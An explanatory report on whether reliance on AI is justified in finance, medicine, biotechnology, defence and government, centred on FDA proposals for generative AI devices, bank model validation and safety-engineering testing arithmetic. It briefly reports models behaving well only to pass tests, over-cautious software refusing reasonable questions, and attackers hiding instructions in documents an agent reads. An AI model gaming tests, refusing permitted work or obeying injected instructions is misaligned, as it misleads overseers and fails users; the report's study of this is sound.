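# Trust and alignment when AI is used in finance, medicine, biotechnology, defence and government

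## What it means to rely on AI where mistakes are costly

Banks, hospitals, laboratories, armed forces and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which an error can cause someone to lose their life, savings or legal rights. An AI system here means software that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or text with some independence from the person running it. A use is mission-critical if the system's failure would cause serious harm or stop an essential service.

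The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, is mission-critical. It merges intelligence and data feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

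Civilian uses of AI include hiring and medical diagnosis. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, issued a memo meant to make it easier to use more AI in federal hiring, including to evaluate applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In medicine, 17% of US doctors now use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

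### How widespread the use is

Finance has the most complete figures. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of these firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% had taken up AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often with outside tools. More than half of the firms using agents were still running pilots. Four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office work. Fraud detection (57%) and credit risk modelling (54%), where errors affect customers, ranked lower.

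Such percentages depend heavily on who is surveyed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of British financial firms had adopted AI. A government survey from early 2025 found adoption of 21% in finance and real estate together, and 16% across the economy. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* links the gap to firm size, since large firms adopted AI first. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority accepted responses to a newer survey until 31 July 2026, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

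In medicine, a widely quoted figure is that 81% of US doctors use AI. The American Medical Association got this figure by adding the 72% who have brought at least one AI tool into their practice to the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use is summarising research and standards of care (39%). Doctors seem to be getting this help outside the approval process for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices in the United States, had 1,614 AI devices in its database in September 2026. None of them used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

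The US government publishes an inventory of its own uses of AI. The latest lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026). The Forum counts 1,757 uses for the year before, a rise of 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives 2,133 for that year, which makes the rise about 69%. Agencies labelled 445 of the current uses "high-impact", 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026).

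The Pentagon runs a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial chatbots. One official told a conference that some 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher official figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, so the officials were presumably counting different things. Biotechnology seems to have no comparable count of users, but it belongs with the other four sectors because of how bad its worst errors could be.

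### Relying on a system and being justified in relying on it

All these numbers measure reliance. People rely on a system when they act as if its output were right and would be worse off if it weren't. They are justified in doing so when they have good grounds to expect it to be right often enough, given how much harm an error would do. People sometimes rely on a system without such grounds, as when tenants ride a lift whose inspection lapsed years ago. They also sometimes avoid a system they have good grounds to rely on, as when nervous travellers drive long distances because they don't trust the safer aeroplane.

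To judge whether Maven picks the right targets, one would need to know how many of the 13,000 strikes hit what the commanders believed they were hitting. The strike count, roughly 340 a day, measures output rather than accuracy, and the doubling of Maven's users is no evidence of accuracy either.

A record of rarely failing at the same job in similar conditions can be a reason to rely on an AI system, but it gives less assurance than it seems to when failures are rare and grave. If a system has handled *n* similar, independent cases without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in a thousand, so an agency that went on to decide a million cases could make a thousand mistakes. The record also becomes out of date once the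 maker updates the model or the cases change. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, warns that a model can keep running while its answers get steadily worse.

Testing partly solves this problem, because testers can look for rare and harmful cases instead of waiting for them to occur. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors said that validation by a trusted body, followed by monitoring, was important to their adopting a tool. But a test is only as good as its resemblance to real use. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) raise a further concern, specific to recent AI, in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. They question whether assurance, the gathering and checking of evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can be reliable when results are hard to reproduce and some models can behave well just to pass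 a test.

Understanding how a system works is a valuable ground for relying on it because it applies to cases that no record or test has covered. An engineer who understands how a bridge carries its load can draw some conclusions about a bridge nobody has built yet. This kind of understanding is what is most lacking for current AI, and 56% of the financial regulators in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey named opacity as a leading risk.

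Relying on AI where mistakes are costly also involves having someone answerable for failure. This gives one party a reason to check the software and gives anyone harmed somewhere to seek redress, though it doesn't make the software itself more accurate. Doctors ranked clear liability first among the regulatory steps that would raise their trust in AI. In finance, there is no agreement on who should be responsible. Among regulators, 38% place primary responsibility on the financial firm that uses the system, compared with 18% of the firms and 16% of the vendors. Both firms and vendors lean towards deciding case by case. American bank supervisors took a firmer line on quantitative models in 2011, when they told each bank to manage the risk that a model it used was wrong, whoever had built it, and to have informed people outside the development team challenge the model. *Why AI safety has to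 live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, takes that guidance as a pattern for AI generally.

Being able to stop a system and undo its actions can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere. Sardana, who designs payment systems, treats AI models as unreliable parts of an architecture that has to be reliable. When the model's confidence drops, control passes to fixed rules or to a person, and operators can reverse what the software has done. This is an engineer's opinion, offered without failure data, and the scheme works only if somebody notices the error in time. Still, it explains why a bank may reasonably let a poorly understood model sort its incoming mail, since a clerk can sort it again. Commanders cannot undo a missile strike, so their justification for relying on a model has to come almost entirely from what they knew beforehand.

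### Why the behaviour of these systems is learned

These systems are poorly understood because of how developers build them. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build many different products. Training such a model begins with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. A program feeds the function text with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts the numbers to make the real word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the function can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on sample answers, human ratings and tasks with a checkable result, until it follows instructions.

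A model's handling of loans is spread across its parameters, the numbers set during training. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse the loan if the debts exceed half the income", so an auditor has no line of code to read. A developer can retrain the model to correct a behaviour, but the same parameters serve many purposes, so the correction may change other behaviour too.

A company turns the model into a product by adding ordinary software that gives it standing instructions and the company's own documents, filters what goes in and out, and provides a screen for the user. An agent also needs a loop in which the model outputs a request, such as to search a database or send a payment. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. The damage an agent can do therefore depends largely on the permissions its owner grants.

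Most users do not build the underlying model. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal processes on outside foundation models, and 76% used models from OpenAI. A model's developer can't settle in advance whether the result will be safe, because the same model may draft birthday messages in one firm and score mortgage applicants in another. The European Union's AI Act reflects this, as *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* points out. Under the Act, both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system have duties, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose.

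### Reliable and misaligned

Five terms for how AI systems succeed or fail are easily confused. *Reliability* is how often a system does its specified task correctly under stated conditions. *Robustness* is how well that performance holds up when conditions change, as with a blurred scan or a market panic. *Security* is resistance to attackers, who might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. *Misuse* is the use of a system for harm, such as getting help to make a virus more dangerous, and it requires no attack because the system is working as its makers built it. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers, its users and the law intend, including in situations nobody specified.

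A system can score well on everything else and still be misaligned. Suppose a clinic sets its scheduling software to minimize the average wait. Seven patients arrive together to see one doctor: a man with chest pain who needs an hour, and six people with minor complaints who need ten minutes each. If the doctor sees the man first, the average wait is about 73 minutes. The software cuts the average to 30 minutes, the lowest possible, by putting him last, so he waits an hour to be seen.

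The software has done its specified task perfectly and will keep doing so, in unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. No intruder or malicious user was involved. But the clinic wanted nobody to be harmed by waiting. This is misspecification, in which a system does what someone asked or rewarded it to do, but that turns out to be the wrong thing. More testing against the stated task would have missed the problem and made the clinic more confident.

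The clinic's problem is easy to solve, since a receptionist would spot it and a programmer could add a rule about urgency. But developers of a foundation model convey much of what they want through examples and rewards, and if these don't match what they really intend, the mismatch may go unnoticed until an unusual case exposes it.

### Five sectors compared

Relying on AI requires stronger grounds in some sectors than in others, because the effects of an error differ greatly between them.

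| Sector | What goes wrong | How fast harm spreads | Can anyone reverse it? | Who bears it | Who regulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Unfair credit decisions, missed fraud, trading losses | Seconds in trading, months in lending | Often, with money; less so after a firm collapses | Customers, investors, sometimes taxpayers | Central banks and financial supervisors |
| Medicine | Missed diagnoses, wrong treatment | One patient at a time, but in every hospital with the same tool | Only if staff catch it early | Patients | Device regulators such as the FDA; hospitals and professional bodies for other tools |
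| Biotechnology | Failed experiments, unsafe products, help for someone making a pathogen | Months in a laboratory, weeks in an outbreak | A failed experiment, yes; an outbreak, no | Trial volunteers, laboratory staff, the public | Drug regulators, biosafety bodies and research funders, each for a part |
| Defence | Strikes on the wrong people, unintended escalation | Minutes | No | Civilians and soldiers | Mostly the armed forces themselves, under the law of war and legislative oversight |
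| Government | Wrongly refused benefits, false accusations, unfair hiring | Across a whole caseload, often unnoticed | Usually on paper; a lost home or job is harder to restore | Claimants and applicants | Largely the agencies themselves, under central rules, auditors and courts |

In defence and government, the body that relies on an AI system also does much of the regulating. US agencies had to bring their high-impact uses up to minimum risk-management standards in April 2026, as FedScoop reported, but the standards don't cover uses that agencies haven't labelled high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management's hiring memo says AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* says agencies apply the label inconsistently and typically describe each use in their inventories in a single sentence.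 An outsider would struggle to judge from such short descriptions whether relying on the AI is justified.

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what would justify relying on AI. Some think existing tests and regulators can establish trust, and an FDA paper on generative AI devices is relevant to their case. Some think general-purpose models fall short of the standards of safety engineering, and others think a reliable system must also be shown to be aligned. The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether the maker or the military user sets the limits. There are also disputes about whether tests predict how medical AI performs with patients, whether human supervisors catch its errors, and whether well-tested trading systems can fail together. Biologists disagree about safeguards that may obstruct legitimate research, and citizens disagree about whether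 anyone can find and correct the errors of government AI. The question of whether safety requirements slow innovation underlies most of these disagreements.

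## The view that existing testing and regulation can establish trust

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without knowing exactly how it works. The FDA approved it because patients who took it in trials did better, and doctors keep it safe by measuring its level in patients' blood. Defenders of existing regulation think regulators and companies can establish trust in AI products in the same way, without tracing each answer through a model's billions of parameters. The company tests the finished product for its intended use, meaning the task, users and setting for which it sells the product. The regulator demands more evidence when an error would do more harm, and both keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale.

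Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Someone who knows this history can reasonably trust a well-run trial more than a convincing explanation.

After an FDA advisory committee met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI, AdvaMed, the lobby group for American device makers, argued that the agency already had sufficient powers before and after a product's launch, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*. The American College of Radiology thought the FDA needed to update its routes to market. In documents for the meeting, FDA staff had raised the concern that the existing framework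 might not accommodate generative AI, according to DiAngelo (2024) in *What does the advent of generative AI mean*.

### How the FDA regulates a medical device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a maker must do before selling one. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, called a predicate. If a device has no predicate but its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use a separate route called De Novo. Class III includes devices such as implanted pacemakers, whose failure could kill the patient, and their makers normally have to run clinical trials. Nearly all AI devices so far have reached the market by comparison with a predicate, which is less demanding than the trials lithium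 had to pass.

Suppose a company has software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. It runs the software on several hundred scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Radiologists who haven't seen the software's answers decide which scans show bleeding. The company works out what share of the bleeds the software caught and how many scans without bleeding it flagged, and breaks the results down by patients' age and sex and by make of scanner. FDA reviewers compare the figures with targets the company set before the test. They can do this without knowing why the software flagged any particular scan.

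Once a device is on sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, along with malfunctions that could cause them. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices and, if necessary, a recall. This works well for a pacemaker battery that dies early but less well for software that misses a bleed, because the staff may never learn that the software had a chance to catch it. The FDA seems to recognize this gap. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, as Malek noted in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

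A company that wants to change its device in a way that could significantly affect safety normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. This would be a heavy burden for software developers, who expect to improve their products several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree some changes with the FDA in advance. The maker of the brain scan software might state in its plan that it will retrain the software on images from two more makes of scanner, test each new version on a fixed set of scans, and release it only if it catches at least as many bleeds as the old one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Any other significant change still needs one. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly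 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The FDA discussion paper of August 2026

The test of the brain scan software relies on a few hundred scans being representative of all the scans it will process. Nobody can draw up a comparable sample for a chatbot that accepts any question in any words. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), FDA officials concede that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing.

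The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out some alternatives. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency states that it is not proposing a policy change or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal policy could be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years after that.

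The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. At the low end, it gives information without suggesting any action, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease. Further along, it directs a person to do something, such as go to an emergency department. Beyond that, it takes the action itself under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts without supervision. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

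The FDA would judge the software's independence by what it does in practice. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Officials would also consider where a long conversation is likely to go, since a chat that begins with general facts can end in advice. They might rate the same software as riskier for patients than for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

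Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the agency, describes two FDA examples that show how the grid works. One is an app that advises a diabetic patient on adjusting long-acting insulin doses. It doesn't act by itself, so it belongs near the middle of the independence axis, but it is high on the consequences axis because too much insulin can kill. The other is software that prescribes antibiotics by itself after a test has confirmed strep throat. It is at the far end of the independence axis but presumably lower on consequences.

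It isn't obvious which of the two products should need more evidence, since each is riskier than the other on one axis. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't indicate how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the regions correspond to Classes I to III. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, in which risk depends on the probability and severity of harm. More independence means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to do harm. If the grid is a rough version of that standard, one could in principle compare the two products by estimating how often each would hurt someone and how badly.

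The FDA's approach to testing draws on how the medical profession assesses doctors. Examiners sample a trainee's knowledge and judgement rather than testing every case the trainee might meet, supervisors watch the trainee with patients, and the profession continues to check afterwards. A company would likewise begin with a large set of laboratory tests (benchmarks). It would also test the final product as users will see it, as well as the underlying foundation model. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

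| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies without sending everyone to hospital; staying within the intended use when users push or trick the software; expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; collecting the right information; calculations such as doses by weight; clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions; performance across dialects, literacy levels and demographic groups |
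| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits; noticing when a tool fails; pausing for human approval before irreversible steps |

Software would also lose marks for excessive caution, such as refusing reasonable questions or sending too many people to hospital. Companies would fix the scoring rules and pass marks beforehand, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. FDA officials consider using a language model as a grader, provided that it is also independent of both. They also recognise that published benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, which would let it score well on questions it has already seen.

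The next step after the benchmarks is what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, because laboratory tests may not predict performance with patients. The lightest option is to run the software on past patients' records. In a shadow deployment, the software runs alongside real care but staff don't see its answers. Actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge how the software handles real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, and the FDA doesn't expect every product to need one. When a question has no single correct answer, graders might compare the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. These standards are quite different, because a product could match the typical clinician and still repeat that clinician's usual mistakes.

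Lenz thinks device engineers already do most of this under other names. She identifies a gap that seems to matter more than terminology for both me-too and novel products.

Engineers normally derive a pass mark from a specification of what the product must do, and the FDA hasn't explained how to write such a specification for software whose outputs vary.

The FDA's boldest question is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before launch if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for gradual decline. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under such a rule, has campaigned for this approach since 2024. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of the software at one moment, whereas monitoring can catch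 failures that nobody predicted. Despite the consultancy's financial interest, the argument is sound, though limited.

But monitoring has to be extensive to replace much of the earlier evidence. Suppose a product answers 100,000 questions a month, one answer in a thousand is dangerous, and clinicians review 300 answers picked at random. About 100 dangerous answers reach patients each month, and the chance that the reviewers see any of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. They would need to read some 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance. Reviewers who knew which topics were risky could do better by concentrating on those. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will follow through on accepting less early evidence in exchange for monitoring. Its guidance on other devices already allows for something similar, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

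The FDA mostly has questions about AI agents. It asks how a product's autonomy, its use of outside tools and the length of its chains of actions should affect what the company has to prove. A chain of actions gives people fewer chances to step in, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Hall Render explains that many agents in hospitals, such as those that arrange appointments or write up notes, may not count as medical devices. An agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action might count as one.

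The FDA's tests can justify trust only in products the FDA reviews, and it seems not to review most of the AI that doctors use to summarise research. It is also unclear how many generative products have passed review. The Medical Futurist counted none in the agency's database, while Innolitics says the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025. The two may define generative products differently, because UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

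### Model validation in banks

Banks have long tested the opaque or complicated models they use for tasks such as setting credit limits and estimating losses. Under the American supervisors' 2011 guidance, validators had to check a model's design and assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with what later happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the validators have to find out why, and they need enough authority to restrict the model's use. A bank that buys a model should get test results from the seller and try the model on its own customers, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

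The main difference between banking and medicine is that in banking the user does much of the testing. This helps because a bank can see how a model performs on its own borrowers, while the maker of a medical device can't test it in every hospital. Under the bank guidance, validators must check the model's results and also judge whether its design makes sense, which is hard to do for a foundation model.

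In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version keeps the principle of independent validation but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banking is therefore a good precedent for trusting a credit model without fully explaining it, but a much weaker one for trusting a chatbot or an agent. A lender can check a credit model's predictions against whether each borrower eventually repaid, but has no equivalent figure for checking a paragraph of advice to a customer.

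### Responses to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Patients, healthcare providers and device firms all commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

Businesses broadly accept the grid but want its boundaries defined. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, complains that companies have no consistent way to place a product on either axis. The FDA has explained that a disclaimer doesn't make an instruction less directive, but it hasn't explained what does. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because without them companies might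 describe similar products differently and reviewers might treat them differently.

The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how someone describes a product could bring a much larger burden. Companies would then design their products to fall just inside the easier category instead of making them safer. This is a fair warning, but it is in some tension with the request for objective criteria, because companies design around clear lines. The FDA could reduce the problem by increasing the required evidence gradually, for instance with larger samples for riskier products. It couldn't eliminate the problem, because some requirements, such as running a prospective study, either apply to a company or don't.

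The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The grid can already separate these tools, because they differ in both independence and consequences. But the FDA's concern about who can spot an error still applies, at least where no clinician sees the output before the patient acts on it.

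The Chamber's objection to the word "competency" is more fundamental. It wants companies to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to avoid implying that software has a doctor's general ability. There is good reason for this. Examiners can sample a trainee's knowledge because human abilities tend to go together, and someone who understands drug interactions can usually be trusted to multiply a dose by a weight. A language model can be excellent at one and erratic at the other, so a high mark on a sample of tasks supports less confidence about untested tasks than it would for a person.

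Doctors and hospitals have been more concerned with who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, which they say developers are best placed to evaluate. The American Medical Association has called for oversight that depends on risk and protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That is close to the FDA's position, so the debate is more about who must produce the evidence than about whether the amount should depend on risk.

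David Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and advocate for autistic people, objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users, though it does ask companies to test across dialects and literacy levels. Someone who describes pain in an unusual way, or takes an instruction very literally, could get worse results from software that does well on average. Companies would find this only if they recruited such people for their tests.

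Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The more the FDA's review of software resembles an examination of a doctor, the harder it is to tell whether the agency is regulating a product or licensing a doctor.

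### When the underlying model changes

The most serious objection to relying on product approval is that the product may change after it is approved. If the insulin app runs on another company's foundation model, that company could update the model to make it friendlier, and the app might then question patients less when they enter an implausible blood sugar reading. The firm that won the approval may not know that the app has changed, but the evidence it gave the FDA would no longer describe the app accurately.

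FDA officials distinguish between changes a device company makes itself, a model's continuing evolution, and updates by an outside developer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has little experience with the last two. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, noted that as of November 2024 the FDA had approved no device that continues to learn in use. The FDA's record with AI therefore comes largely from software that stays fixed between releases.

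One idea in the discussion paper would give the FDA more information about the underlying model. A developer could send the agency a confidential file describing the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on medical benchmarks and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, companies that build devices on the model could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. The FDA already accepts files of this kind, called master files, for other components. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its device was safe.

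These files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, because device companies would prefer a model that made review easier. That seems plausible for developers who want medical customers. But a file only gives the FDA information about a model, and an update to the model can still reach patients before anyone has tested it in the device.

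Device companies can do more to prevent this themselves. They can require in their contracts advance notice of changes and continued access to a fixed version of the model. Such access lasts only until the developer retires that version, but it gives the company time to test the next one. A company can also keep a model's parameters on its own computers and run the model there, so nobody else can alter it. Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would catch a fall in the abilities the test measures, but it could miss the friendlier insulin app if no test case included an implausible reading.

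Change plans, in which a company describes in advance how it will retrain its own software, are harder to adapt to products built on another company's foundation model, because the company can't describe how that model will change. It could instead specify the tests and promise that no new version will reach patients until it has passed them. The FDA would then be approving a procedure for accepting changes it had never seen. That is defensible if the company controls when a new version goes live and the tests cover the dangerous cases. Without that control, approval provides evidence about the version the FDA reviewed but little evidence about the one a patient is using.

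## The view that general-purpose models fall short of safety engineering standards

The FDA's proposals would let a company choose the pass mark for its own product, provided it did so before the test. Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and weapons think somebody other than the maker should first decide how much harm people will accept from that kind of system. The maker should then have to show that its design stays within the limit. By this standard, a foundation model falls short even before testing because it has no bounded task. Its developer can't list the situations it will face, and so can't show how often it will do harm in them.

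This approach follows the example of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that a reactor should never expose the public to a risk of more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Designers would aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts that Starr also thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it.

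### How engineers show that a machine is safe enough

One example is a hospital pump that drips morphine into patients after surgery. A nurse types in a rate, and the pump's software turns a motor at the matching speed. A separate cut-off stops the motor if morphine flows faster than a fixed maximum.

Engineers first define where the pump will be used and for whom, which they call its operating domain. Here the domain is adults on a surgical ward, with one strength of morphine and trained nurses. A child at home is outside it, so nothing the engineers establish about the ward applies to that child.

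The engineers then do a hazard analysis, looking for ways the pump could hurt someone. In the terms of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), morphine is the hazard, a pump running too fast is a hazardous event, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers can work backwards from an overdose to its possible causes, such as a nurse typing 10 instead of 1.0. They can also work forwards from each part, asking what would happen if, for example, the motor stuck on. The best remedy is to remove the hazard, perhaps by loading the syringe with too little morphine to kill an adult. If nurses would then have to change syringes too often, the engineers reduce the risk instead, with a measure such as the cut-off. Some risk always remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more protection.

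Suppose a group of hospitals runs 100,000 of these infusions a year, and in 100 of them a mistake would deliver morphine at a deadly rate if nothing stopped it. Over ten years, the cut-off will be needed 1,000 times. If the group will tolerate at most one such overdose in that time, the cut-off may fail only once. Industry sorts protective devices into safety integrity levels by how often they fail when needed. The table gives the highest failure rate each level allows, on the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, and the number of trials without a failure that would support that rate at 95% confidence.

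| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The cut-off has to reach level 3, and its maker could run 3,000 trials on a workbench in a few weeks.

The maker puts all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. The main claim is that the pump will not cause more than one fatal overdose in ten years on these wards. It rests on narrower claims about typing errors, software faults and stuck motors, which rest in turn on the test results. The maker also has to argue that each result supports its claim. Three thousand clean trials support the claim about the cut-off only if the faults on the workbench resemble those on a ward, and a critic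 might point out that every trial used a new pump. British regulators first required safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. The maker is supposed to keep the document up to date until the last pump goes out of service.

Now suppose the hospitals let a foundation model read each patient's notes and set the rate. The notes can contain anything a doctor might write, so the operating domain has no clear limits. Engineers can ask what happens if the motor sticks, but the model has no comparable parts whose failures they could list. They can still treat the whole model as one component and measure how often it fails, but then they rely almost entirely on testing.

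### The arithmetic of testing

The trial counts in the table use the earlier rule that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The hospitals would need about three million such trials to show that a model sets a deadly rate less than once in a million infusions. At 1,000 trials a day, that would take more than eight years.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Good systems can also fail such a test through bad luck. A model that makes a deadly mistake once in two million infusions, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without one.

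The trials also have to be independent and reflect real conditions. If testers produce three million cases by rewording 3,000 patient histories a thousand times each, those cases may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials, since a model that misunderstands a history will often misunderstand the reworded versions too. If the histories leave out patients with failing kidneys, who clear morphine's by-products slowly, no number of trials will reveal the model's mistakes with those patients.

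Aircraft makers must meet safety targets that testing alone can't verify. Regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years of flight. Engineers instead combine parts that they understand. Two protective devices that each fail one time in 1,000 will fail together one time in a million, provided that nothing makes them fail at the same moment. A few thousand trials of each device, plus a careful study of what the two have in common, can then replace millions of trials of the pair. A second copy of the same language model adds much less protection, because it will probably make the same mistake about the same patient.

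These trials are evidence about one version of a system in one setting. An engineer who gives the pump a brighter screen can argue that the cut-off is unchanged and keep the pump's test record. A developer who retrains a model can't easily argue this, because retraining can unintentionally change the doses it picks, so strictly the count of trials goes back to zero. The same happens if the hospitals move an unchanged model to a children's ward, since none of the earlier trials involved children. At 1,000 trials a day, developers who update a model every few months will never reach three million trials of one version.

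### The AI Now Institute on national security

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They apply the engineers' view to military use of foundation models. They argue that nobody with democratic authority has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and AI safety organisations have in effect decided it themselves, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human survival as reasons to move fast.

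They also think these groups have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and stripped it of meaning. Developers measure a model's general abilities, or hire people to provoke it into bad answers, and present the results as evidence of safety. But aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and wouldn't approve "vehicles" in general. A high score on a broad set of puzzles likewise gives a commander little evidence about whether a model can identify targets.

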